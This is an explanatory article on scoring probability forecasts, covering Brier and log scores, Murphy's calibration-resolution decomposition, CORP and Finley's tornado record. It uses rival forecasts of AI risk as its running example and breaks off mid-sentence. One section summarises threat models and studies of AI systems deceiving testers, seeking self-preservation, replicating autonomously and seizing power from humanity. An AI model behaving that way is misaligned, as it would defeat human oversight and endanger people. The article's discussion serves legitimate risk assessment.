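# Forecast skill, calibration and resolution, and what track records show about rival forecasts of AI risk

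## How probability forecasts are scored, and what a threat model predicts

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what later happened and scoring them numerically. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, since they issue probabilities every day and soon learn the outcomes. Economists, psychologists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments later adopted these methods. They are now part of the debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, where many of the disputed claims concern events decades away.

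Suppose Anna fears that AI systems will one day escape human control, while Ben thinks that unlikely and worries more about people using AI to make weapons. Both have answered several hundred forecasting questions about elections, wars and new AI products, and Anna's answers were more accurate. Her record surely counts for something, but how much it should count depends on what the score measured and whether her view of AI influenced her answers.

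### Two scoring rules

A single probability is hard to mark right or wrong. If Anna gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she hasn't clearly made a mistake, because she gave that outcome a 30% chance. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a US Weather Bureau paper, describes how arbitrary grading systems lead to "hedging" or "playing the system", in which forecasters work out which forecast will score best, often an easier task than predicting the weather.

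Brier's remedy, now called the Brier score, codes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, squares it, and averages over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

If Anna says 70% and the event happens, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not happen, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better: zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who was certain and wrong. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures are twice as large as modern ones.)

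The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same 70% forecast, it is ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Higher is better, and zero is again perfect, though some statisticians flip the sign. The two rules differ most on forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a forecast of 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is only slightly worse. Their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays there however good their later forecasts are.

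Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If Anna believes 70% and states some other number q, her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², so any departure from 0.7 increases her penalty. Her expected log score also peaks at q = 0.7, where it is −0.61, compared with −0.76 if she exaggerates to 90%.

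Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between probability and outcome, Anna's expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and she would minimize it by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, compare scoring rules on 16,015 records of sea-level pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts were overconfident, with errors larger than their stated spread implied. Four proper rules gave the best scores when the spread was widened by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. Two improper rules rewarded unjustified certainty, giving the best scores when the spread was shrunk to a twentieth or a fiftieth of its size.

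Proper rules can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. In an invented case with four questions, Ben gives 95% to the actual outcome on three and 2% on the fourth, while Anna gives 50% every time. Ben narrowly wins on the average Brier score, with 0.242 to Anna's 0.25 (lower is better). Anna comfortably wins on the total log score, with −2.77 to Ben's −4.07 (higher is better). Whether one bad miss should outweigh three good calls depends on what the forecasts are for. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

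### Base rates and skill

A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. The ten actual rain forecasts in Brier's paper scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the base rate, which is the share of events that occur in the set of questions being scored, was 0.3. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have said 30% every time. On the modern scale, they would have scored 0.49 on each of the three wet occasions and 0.09 on each of the seven dry ones, for an average of 0.21.

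The skill score is the fraction by which a forecaster improves on such a reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score) = 1 − 0.095 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.55

The forecaster removed a little over half of the error that would come from forecasting the base rate every time. A skill score of 1 is perfect, zero is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse. The score depends somewhat on the choice of reference. Nobody knew beforehand that it would rain on exactly three occasions. If past records had suggested 20%, the reference score would have been 0.22 and the skill score 0.57.

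Without this correction, a forecaster can look good just by answering easy questions. Suppose Ben answers only questions about unlikely events, 5% of which happen, and says 5% every time. His Brier score is 0.0475, half that of the rain forecaster, but he has shown no skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat raw scores as directly comparable only when both forecasters faced exactly the same situations. Skill scores help when the situations differ, but they are not quite proper, so a forecaster with few questions can sometimes score better by reporting probabilities slightly different from the ones they believe.

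### Why a comparison of records is a comparison of hypotheses

The log score has a property that makes it especially useful for the dispute between Anna and Ben. Suppose that both answer three questions, with these invented results:

| Question | Outcome | Anna's probability | Ben's probability | Anna gave to the outcome | Ben gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
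| 2 | happened | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | did not happen | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Anna gave the whole run of outcomes a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336. Ben gave it 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. The likelihood ratio is the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability that the other gave, here 0.336 ÷ 0.08 = 4.2. Now take logarithms. Anna's log scores add up to −1.09 and Ben's to −2.53. The difference is 1.44, which is the logarithm of 4.2. This is no accident of the numbers, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

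Anna's total log score − Ben's total log score = ln(likelihood ratio)

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, also uses the likelihood ratio to compare hypotheses. It multiplies the prior odds by the ratio to get the new odds. A reader who thought Anna's and Ben's pictures of the world equally credible should now favour Anna's by 4.2 to 1, a probability of about 81%. A reader who began at 10 to 1 against Anna's should move to about 2.4 to 1 against, and so still favour Ben's despite Anna's better record. Gneiting and Raftery trace the identity to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence". They note that the identity holds for any forecasting rule, whether or not a formal statistical model produced it.

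Multiplying across the questions is safe if Anna and Ben state each probability after seeing how the earlier questions turned out. If they state all three at the start, multiplying treats the questions as independent, and questions about AI seldom are. One year of unexpectedly fast progress can settle a dozen of them in the same direction, and counting each as separate evidence would then make the winner's lead look much stronger than it is.

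### Calibration and resolution

An overall score combines two different abilities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is the ability to tell cases apart, so that events happen much more often after high forecasts than after low ones. In 1973, the American meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the exact formula that separates the two.

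A forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts can't help anyone decide whether to move a picnic from Tuesday to Wednesday. A second forecaster says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. These forecasts are badly calibrated, but listeners who noticed the pattern could correct the numbers and know which days would be wet. No correction would do the same for the first forecaster, whose numbers don't distinguish one day from another. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. A reputation for good calibration is therefore weaker support for Anna than it sounds, since she could have earned it by staying close to base rates.

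Here, "resolution" always means the ability to tell cases apart, which is Murphy's sense of the word. Forecasters also commonly say that a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known. That meaning is unrelated, so we say that a question "settles" instead.

### What a threat model predicts

Anna and Ben favour different threat models. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the example of power-seeking, in which highly capable AI systems acquire power and use it to disempower humanity or kill everyone. Another is misuse, in which AI advice lets a terrorist group build a biological weapon that it could not have built alone. In Bales's own model, disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms make one another worse until civilisation suffers irreversible damage. Shah, in *The Importance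 of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, argues that a threat model should combine a development model of how people come to build powerful AI with a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe.

Each threat model has a final claim, usually that a catastrophe will or may happen by some date, and intermediate claims that lead to it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Dung whose final claim is that humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100. The argument's premises are that people can build AI capable of this by then, that competition will lead them to build it, that some of it will have goals its makers did not intend, and that such AI will try to take power because power helps with almost any goal. The final claim will not be resolved for most of a lifetime, and if it came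 true, the forecasts probably could not be scored. Intermediate claims can be resolved much sooner. They may concern capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to an outside server, the behaviour of systems, such as whether they deceive the people testing them, or incidents in the world.

Uuk and colleagues drew eight such properties from the literature on loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence "weakly plausible" for six properties, conflicting for autonomous replication, and leaning slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. These labels grade the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities, so no scoring rule applies to them. Uuk and colleagues declined to combine the eight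 into one estimate for loss of control. In the threat models the properties are necessary, but nobody knows whether together they would be enough, or how they combine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna's threat model gives a 90% chance that some necessary capability appears by 2030, and that Ben's gives 60%. If the capability appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 in Anna's favour. If it does not, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 in Ben's favour. A threat model can therefore lose a lot of support when a step it requires doesn't happen on time, but it gains only a little when the step does happen, because people who doubt the catastrophe often expect the step too.

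Threat models also differ in how much of them can be scored. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one account of sudden loss of control as a short chain: a superintelligent AI exists, it makes bioweapons and drones, and humanity dies out. The paper notes that people who discuss this risk tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios. Almost nothing in such a chain can be checked before humanity dies out. More of Bales's model can be checked, since anyone can count cyberattacks. But its central claim is that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone, which is hard to test because no one will observe the separate harms. Bales also assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for humans to follow. If either assumption fails, the model makes no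 forecast that can be scored.

### Scoring a person and scoring a model

A scoring rule can grade Anna's probabilities directly, but it can't grade her threat model until someone attaches numbers to it. Other people who share the model may attach quite different numbers. Suppose three people who hold it give some event by 2028 probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, a sceptic gives it 50%, and it happens. Against the sceptic, the first has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, the second 1.2 and the third 0.6. The outcome raises the standing of the first two relative to the sceptic and lowers that of the third, even though all three hold the same threat model.

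This problem arises in statistics whenever a hypothesis leaves some quantity open. The usual treatment, given by Gneiting and Raftery, is to average the probability of the outcomes over the values the hypothesis allows, weighting each value by how plausible it is under the hypothesis. With equal weights, the three holders' probabilities average 60%, and the threat model beats the sceptic by 1.2 to 1. For several questions, one multiplies each holder's probabilities together before averaging across holders. The weights are a matter of judgement, and if the threat model is vague, its defenders can choose them after the fact. A fair test needs the numbers in writing beforehand, from people whom the other side accepts as speaking for the model.

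A person's record also reflects much besides their threat model. Anna may have beaten Ben because she reads the news more carefully, knows how often companies miss their own release dates, or updates faster. Those habits are a reason to take her seriously on other questions, to the extent that the skill carries over, but they aren't evidence for loss of control in particular. If most of her lead comes from questions about elections, on which her threat model and Ben's imply the same probabilities, then the likelihood ratio between the two threat models on those questions is 1, however large the gap between their scores.

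## Rain forecasts: how Murphy divided the error into three parts

Anna's lead over Ben might come from better calibration, better resolution, or both, and an average score doesn't show which. Weather forecasters had the same problem when they began to score probabilities of rain. In 1950 Brier tabulated 85 such forecasts. It rained after only 7% of the forecasts below 20%, and after half of the forecasts of 80% or more. So the forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but the high probabilities were far too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

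In 1963 the American meteorologist Frederick Sanders described probability forecasting as two tasks, sorting occasions into groups by how likely rain seems and then giving each group a probability. He found that the Brier score is the sum of two numbers, one for each task. Murphy's 1973 formula splits the sorting number in two, to separate the forecaster's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, credit both men with the result. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, says Murphy's own derivation was long and relied on repeated quadratic equations and geometry, though a shorter one needs only school algebra.

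### Deriving the formula

Take N forecasts and put all those with the same stated probability into one group. Each group has three numbers:

- p, the probability that the forecaster stated
- n, the number of forecasts in the group
- f, the observed frequency, meaning the share of those n occasions on which the event happened

Write b for the base rate over all N occasions, and y for a single outcome, coded 1 or 0 as before.

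Within one group, every forecast has the same p, and its squared error is (p − y)². Add and subtract f inside the bracket, then expand:

(p − y)² = [(p − f) + (f − y)]² = (p − f)² + 2(p − f)(f − y) + (f − y)²

Now average over the group. The first term is the same for every forecast. The middle term averages to zero, because the outcomes y average f. In the last term, a share f of the outcomes are 1 and contribute (f − 1)² each, while the remaining share, 1 − f, contribute f² each. That makes f(1 − f)² + (1 − f)f², which simplifies to f(1 − f). Hence

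group's average score = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

These are Sanders's two numbers. The first measures how wrong the label is. The second measures how mixed the group's outcomes are, and it is zero if they were all the same.

To get the overall Brier score, average across the groups, giving each a weight of n/N. Writing Σ for "add up over all groups":

Brier score = Σ (n/N)(p − f)² + Σ (n/N) f(1 − f)

Murphy's further step compares the second sum with b(1 − b), the score of someone who states the base rate every time. The weighted average of the group frequencies is b, so the difference between the two is

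b(1 − b) − Σ (n/N) f(1 − f) = Σ (n/N) f² − b² = Σ (n/N)(f − b)²

The last expression is the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate. Substituting it gives Murphy's formula:

Brier score = Σ (n/N)(p − f)² − Σ (n/N)(f − b)² + b(1 − b)

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Meteorologists call it "reliability", which is confusing because lower values are better. Resolution is the mean squared gap between the group frequencies and the base rate, and it is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions and is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

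Resolution can never exceed uncertainty, and the two are equal only if each group contains only events or only non-events. Dividing the formula by uncertainty lets us rewrite the skill score as resolution minus calibration error, all divided by uncertainty. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if their resolution is larger than their calibration error.

### Two forecasters and a hundred days

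Suppose two forecasters cover the same 100 days, of which 30 are wet. Forecaster A forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B forecasts 80% on 40 days, of which 24 are wet, and 20% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet.

A has a single group in which the stated probability, the observed frequency and the base rate are all 0.3. Calibration error and resolution are both zero, and A's Brier score is the uncertainty term, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. B has two groups:

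| B's forecast | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Part of calibration error | Part of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.016 | 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.036 |
| 20% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.006 | 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.024 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

B's Brier score is therefore 0.022 − 0.060 + 0.21 = 0.172, and the skill score is 1 − 0.172 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.18. Scoring each day directly gives the same Brier score. B's forecast was off by 0.2 on 24 wet days and 54 dry days, and by 0.8 on 16 dry days and 6 wet days. The squared errors add up to 78 × 0.04 + 22 × 0.64 = 17.2, or 0.172 a day.

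B is overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts are still better. Anyone who has the record can improve them further without knowing anything about the weather. Replacing B's 80% forecasts with 60% and its 20% forecasts with 10% removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.21 − 0.060 = 0.150. A's forecasts can't be improved this way, because replacing 30% with any other single number only adds calibration error.

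The main practical lesson of the formula is that a reader can use a forecaster's record to correct poor calibration but not to improve resolution, which depends on what the forecaster knew. A was perfectly calibrated without any such information, and a forecaster who knows nothing can pass some calibration tests. Correcting B's forecasts also assumes that B's habits stay the same. If B reads the record too and becomes more cautious, a reader who keeps turning 80% into 60% will overcorrect.

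Resolution does not depend on the stated probabilities themselves, provided that they differ. The earlier forecaster who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one is an example. With the same 30 wet days in 100, this forecaster has a calibration error of 0.4² = 0.16 but a perfect resolution of 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.16. That is already better than B's, and recalibration would reduce it to zero.

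People who act on the numbers as stated have more reason to care about calibration, because a large enough calibration error can cancel the benefit of real information. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) constructs a forecaster who always knows the exact chance of the event, which is equally often 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster reports that chance correctly, except for saying 100% whenever it is 55%. The base rate is again 30% and the uncertainty term 0.21. Resolution is 0.029, but the single exaggeration produces a calibration error of 0.45² ÷ 6 ≈ 0.034. The expected Brier score is therefore about 0.215, slightly worse than A's.

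### Other scores and other reference forecasts

Siegert obtained the same three terms without a grouping formula by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the originals, the same forecasts after recalibration, and a reference such as the base rate.

calibration error = score of issued forecasts − score of recalibrated forecasts

resolution = score of reference forecast − score of recalibrated forecasts

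uncertainty = score of reference forecast

For B these are 0.172 − 0.150 = 0.022, 0.21 − 0.150 = 0.060, and 0.21, as before. Since they are only differences between scores, the same recipe works for any score. Here it is for B under the Brier score and under the average log score, with the sign of the log score reversed so that lower is better in both columns:

| | Brier score | Log score, sign reversed |
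|---|---|---|
| B's forecasts as issued | 0.172 | 0.528 |
| B's forecasts recalibrated | 0.150 | 0.464 |
| Base rate every day | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.064 |
| Resolution | 0.060 | 0.147 |

Under the log score, calibration error can be infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a contest to forecast solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184, a little better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193, but its log score was infinitely bad because it had given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. Recalibration would replace that zero with the outcome's observed frequency, which is above zero, and so make the score finite. The infinite penalty is therefore all calibration error, and it doesn't measure how well the agency distinguished quiet days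 from active ones.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that the split exists for every strictly proper score, meaning one under which only the honest forecast is best. The proof uses two quantities from the earlier example, in which a forecaster who believes 70% and states q expects a Brier score of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The 0.21, which Bröcker calls the entropy, is the penalty that remains even if the stated probability is right. The (q − 0.7)², called the divergence, is the additional penalty for stating the wrong number. Every strictly proper score has its own entropy and divergence, which can replace f(1 − f) and (p − f)² in the derivation. Uncertainty is then the entropy of the base rate, resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and the group frequencies, and calibration error is the average divergence between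 the stated probabilities and the group frequencies. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had proved this in 1982 for events with two outcomes. Bröcker, who came across their result only while preparing his paper, extended it to any finite list of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine.

Bröcker also relates resolution to a definition of "better informed" that doesn't involve scores. One forecaster is better informed than another if they could produce a statistical copy of the other's forecasts using only their own forecasts and, where necessary, coin tosses. B is better informed than A, because B could copy A by ignoring the sky and saying 30%, whereas A could never copy B. B's resolution must therefore be at least as high as A's under every strictly proper score. Often neither forecaster can copy the other, perhaps because one understands thunderstorms and the other sea fog. Bröcker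 expects the ranking to depend on the score in such cases. He also notes that being better informed doesn't guarantee a better score when forecasters are miscalibrated, which is how Siegert's all-knowing exaggerator could score worse than A.

The freedom to choose a reference forecast matters as much as the freedom to choose a score. Siegert argues that the base rate is often a poor reference when the outcomes follow a trend or the seasons, because anyone could do better without expertise. Suppose that half of the 100 days fell in winter, when 25 were wet, and half in summer, when 5 were. An almanac that gives 50% for every winter day and 10% for every summer day scores

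0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.125 + 0.045 = 0.17

which narrowly beats B's 0.172. Measured against the almanac, B's resolution is 0.17 − 0.150 = 0.02 and not 0.06. Siegert found a similar drop in real forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of warming. On a score for forecasts of quantities, measured in degrees, resolution was 0.079 with the long-run record of temperatures as the reference, and 0.043 with a simple forecast based on the previous summer. The forecasts themselves had not changed.

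### Choosing the groups

The derivation assumes that the forecaster uses a handful of distinct probabilities, many times each. But Anna may say 71% once and 73% once. If each forecast forms its own group, every observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and her resolution is perfect regardless of what she knew. The usual remedy is to put neighbouring probabilities into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and treat each bin as a group.

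When forecasts are grouped into bins, Murphy's three terms usually no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Stephenson and colleagues derive two further terms, which measure how much the forecasts within a bin vary and how closely that variation tracks the outcomes. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With only a few bins, the sum of the three usual terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25%.

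The result can also depend heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted observed frequencies against stated probabilities for rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different charts from the same forecasts when they used 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. An analyst who preferred one forecaster could try several bin widths and publish the chart that made that forecaster look best.

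Their own method, CORP, leaves no such choice. It requires only that the recalibrated probability never falls as the stated probability rises. CORP puts the forecasts in ascending order, each in its own group. Wherever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, CORP merges the two, and it repeats this until no such pair is left. In an invented example, the forecasts are 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and the event happens after the 30%, 60% and 90% forecasts, so the observed frequencies are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The frequency drops from 1 to 0 between the 30% and 40% forecasts, so CORP merges them into a group with a frequency of one half. The recalibrated probabilities are then 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. No other recalibration that keeps this order scores better on the same data under any proper score.

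CORP then takes differences between scores, as Siegert does, and calls the results miscalibration and discrimination. They equal Murphy's calibration error and resolution for a forecaster like B, who uses a few distinct probabilities and whose higher forecasts go with higher frequencies. The two methods give different results for someone who says 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one. Murphy's formula gives this person perfect resolution, because the two forecasts completely separate wet days from dry ones. CORP does not allow the order of the forecasts to be reversed, so it merges them into one group and gives zero discrimination.

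Dimitriadis and his co-authors applied the method to four sets of forecasts for Niamey, covering 86 days in the rainy season of 2016. The uncertainty term was 0.244 for all of them. The last column subtracts miscalibration from the Brier score:

| Forecast for Niamey | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble of 52 weather simulations | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
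| Reference forecast from past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Statistical forecast from past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The European ensemble, which Dimitriadis and colleagues describe as world-leading, had the worst raw score, below even a forecast that stated the base rate every day. But it distinguished wet days from dry ones better than the two forecasts just below it in the table, and after recalibration it would have beaten both. The third row shows an actual correction, which removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination, so repairing calibration is messier in practice than it was for B. But with 86 days of data, the 0.014 difference in discrimination might well be due to chance.

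### What small samples do to the split

Murphy's terms describe a past record exactly, but as estimates of a forecaster's ability they overstate both resolution and calibration error. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical* (2011) warns that the terms give too optimistic an idea of the score recalibration could achieve, and that an assessment based on them alone will mislead.

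Suppose a forecaster has no information and assigns 10 different probabilities at random to 38 questions with a base rate of about 30%. Each probability covers roughly four questions. Among four questions, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and it will often land far from 30%. Murphy's formula counts every such departure as resolution. The average amount gained in this way is

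spurious resolution = (K − 1) ÷ (N − 1) × uncertainty = 9 ÷ 37 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05

where K is the number of distinct probabilities and N the number of questions. This is nearly as much as B's 0.060, which reflected real knowledge. B used two probabilities over 100 days, so the same formula puts the part of B's resolution that could be expected from chance alone at only 1 ÷ 99 × 0.21 ≈ 0.002.

The formula comes from sampling theory. If n outcomes are drawn at random from the N, the squared distance between their frequency and the base rate b averages b(1 − b)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1). Weighting each group's average by n/N and summing over the K groups gives the formula. The spurious resolution is zero if every question gets the same probability. It rises to the whole uncertainty term if every question gets a different one, so a forecaster who knows nothing appears to have perfect resolution.

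Chance adds the same amount to calibration error as to resolution, and the two cancel in the Brier score, so only its division into parts is biased. A forecaster with a short record and many different probabilities looks both better informed and worse calibrated than they are. A reader who believes both findings will overestimate how much recalibration would help.

Siegert converted temperature forecasts for 27 summers into probabilities that each summer would be hotter than the one before. The eight highest probabilities averaged 89%, and all eight of those summers were hotter. Recalibrating by observed frequency therefore raises 89% to 100%, based on only eight summers. With five bins, the measured calibration error was 0.022. When Siegert instead fitted a smooth curve to the same 27 outcomes, the error was 0.010, so changing the method removed more than half of the apparent room for improvement.

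Christopher Ferro and Thomas Fricker proposed a correction in 2012, which Siegert sets out and tests. It estimates the chance scatter of each group from the group's own outcomes and subtracts the total,

Σ (n/N) × f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

from both calibration error and resolution. It then adds b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty, so that the overall score stays the same. For B, calibration error goes from 0.022 to 0.019, resolution from 0.060 to 0.059 and uncertainty from 0.210 to 0.212, and the Brier score is still 0.172.

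The correction skips any group with only one forecast, where it is needed most, because a single forecast gives no estimate of the group's scatter. Some bias therefore always remains. Corrected terms can also take impossible values, such as a negative resolution or an uncertainty above 0.25. Siegert suggests shrinking the correction until every term is back in its permitted range. In his simulation of 100 records with 250 forecasts each, the correction reduced the average error in resolution from 0.0032 to −0.0003. But it made the estimates slightly more variable from record to record and slightly raised the average squared error of the uncertainty term.

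Removing bias does not reduce the error due to chance, which is usually the larger problem. Siegert also examined ten years of daily forecasts of whether Dresden would be more than 5°C warmer than normal the next day. With over 3,000 forecasts, resolution was 0.054, plus or minus about 0.007. Calibration error was 0.0009, with a margin of error about as large as the estimate. These margins were calculated as if successive days were independent, but warm days tend to follow warm days, so the margins are probably too narrow. Anna and Ben have only a few hundred questions each, many of them on the same few subjects, so the margins around their terms will be much wider.

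### Why scores from different questions don't compare

Because the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula differs between lists of questions, Anna's Brier score on one list can't be compared directly with Ben's on another. Ben's score of 0.0475 on unlikely events, which took no skill, came entirely from that term. If nothing on a list happens, as is usually the case with catastrophes, uncertainty and resolution are both zero and the whole score is calibration error.

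Everyone agrees that rain is the event in a rain forecast, but a question about politics or technology can be worded either way, and the wording alone can change the three parts. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight happen. Calibration error and resolution are zero, and uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is also the Brier score. Now suppose five of the questions are reversed, so that "Will the minister resign?" becomes "Will the minister stay?", and that four of those five original events had happened. The forecaster's view is the same, but it is now recorded as 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for five others, one of which happens. The base rate is 50%, uncertainty is 0.25 and resolution is 0.09. The rewording leaves the Brier score at 0.16 but raises the skill score from zero to 0.36.

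Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, deal with this by shuffling the order of the possible answers many times, splitting the score after each shuffle and averaging the results. For yes-or-no questions, this brings the base rate close to 50%. They concede that this base rate has no real-world meaning, but it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

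They tried the method on four forecasting systems from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each system made 8,968 daily forecasts, but these covered only 76 questions, so they amount to far fewer than 8,968 independent pieces of evidence. The scores use Brier's original scale and so run higher than modern ones. System 1 had the highest resolution (0.607, against 0.597 for System 2) but the worst score of the four (0.353, against 0.320), because its calibration error was the largest (0.198, against 0.149). System 2 is the better choice for someone who would use the forecasts unaltered, though someone able to recalibrate them might prefer System 1, if its 0.010 lead in resolution on 76 questions is real.

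All four systems answered the same questions, so they had the same uncertainty term, 0.769. Apart from small rounding effects, any difference between their scores came from calibration and resolution. Merkle and Hartman add that if two forecasters have equal Brier scores under these conditions, neither can be better than the other on both calibration and resolution.

Dividing by the uncertainty term, as the skill score does, only partly corrects for differences between sets of questions, because two sets can have the same base rate but differ in how much anyone could have known beforehand. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in each of two towns. In the first, clouds build up over the sea the evening before rain, and the best possible forecast is 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest. The highest attainable resolution is 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12, and the best attainable Brier score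 is 0.09. In the second town, showers form with little warning. The best possible forecast is 40% on half the days and 20% on the other half, so the highest attainable resolution is 0.01 and the best attainable Brier score is 0.20. A forecaster who scores 0.20 in the second town has a skill score of only 0.05 despite using all the available information, while one who scores 0.15 in the first has a skill score of 0.29 despite achieving only half the attainable resolution.

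Nobody knows the attainable resolution for real questions. If Anna forecast next month's product launches and Ben forecast wars several years away, the difference between their skill scores might reflect only how predictable their questions were. Comparing them only on questions they both answered on the same dates avoids this problem, because the uncertainty term and the attainable resolution are then the same for both.

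## Tornado warnings: scoring forecasts of rare events and catastrophes

Giving Anna and Ben the same questions doesn't help much if the event they are forecasting almost never happens. Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May he had covered 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, stating once or twice a day whether conditions in each were favourable for tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history he wrote two decades after deriving his formula, pools the results:

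| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 (28 + 2,680) of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

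But Finley did have some ability to predict tornadoes. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.85% of his other forecasts, so they were 33 times as common after a warning. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't show this, because nearly all of his correct forecasts were for quiet occasions that anyone could have predicted.

### What Finley's critics proposed

Gilbert's own measure leaves out the 2,680 quiet occasions that Finley called correctly, and then subtracts the hits that luck would have produced. If Finley had scattered his 100 warnings at random, about 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 ≈ 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. Gilbert subtracted this number from the hits, and also from the total number of occasions with a warning, a tornado or both:

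(28 − 1.8) ÷ (100 + 51 − 28 − 1.8) ≈ 0.216

The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned of and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he had raised a false alarm:

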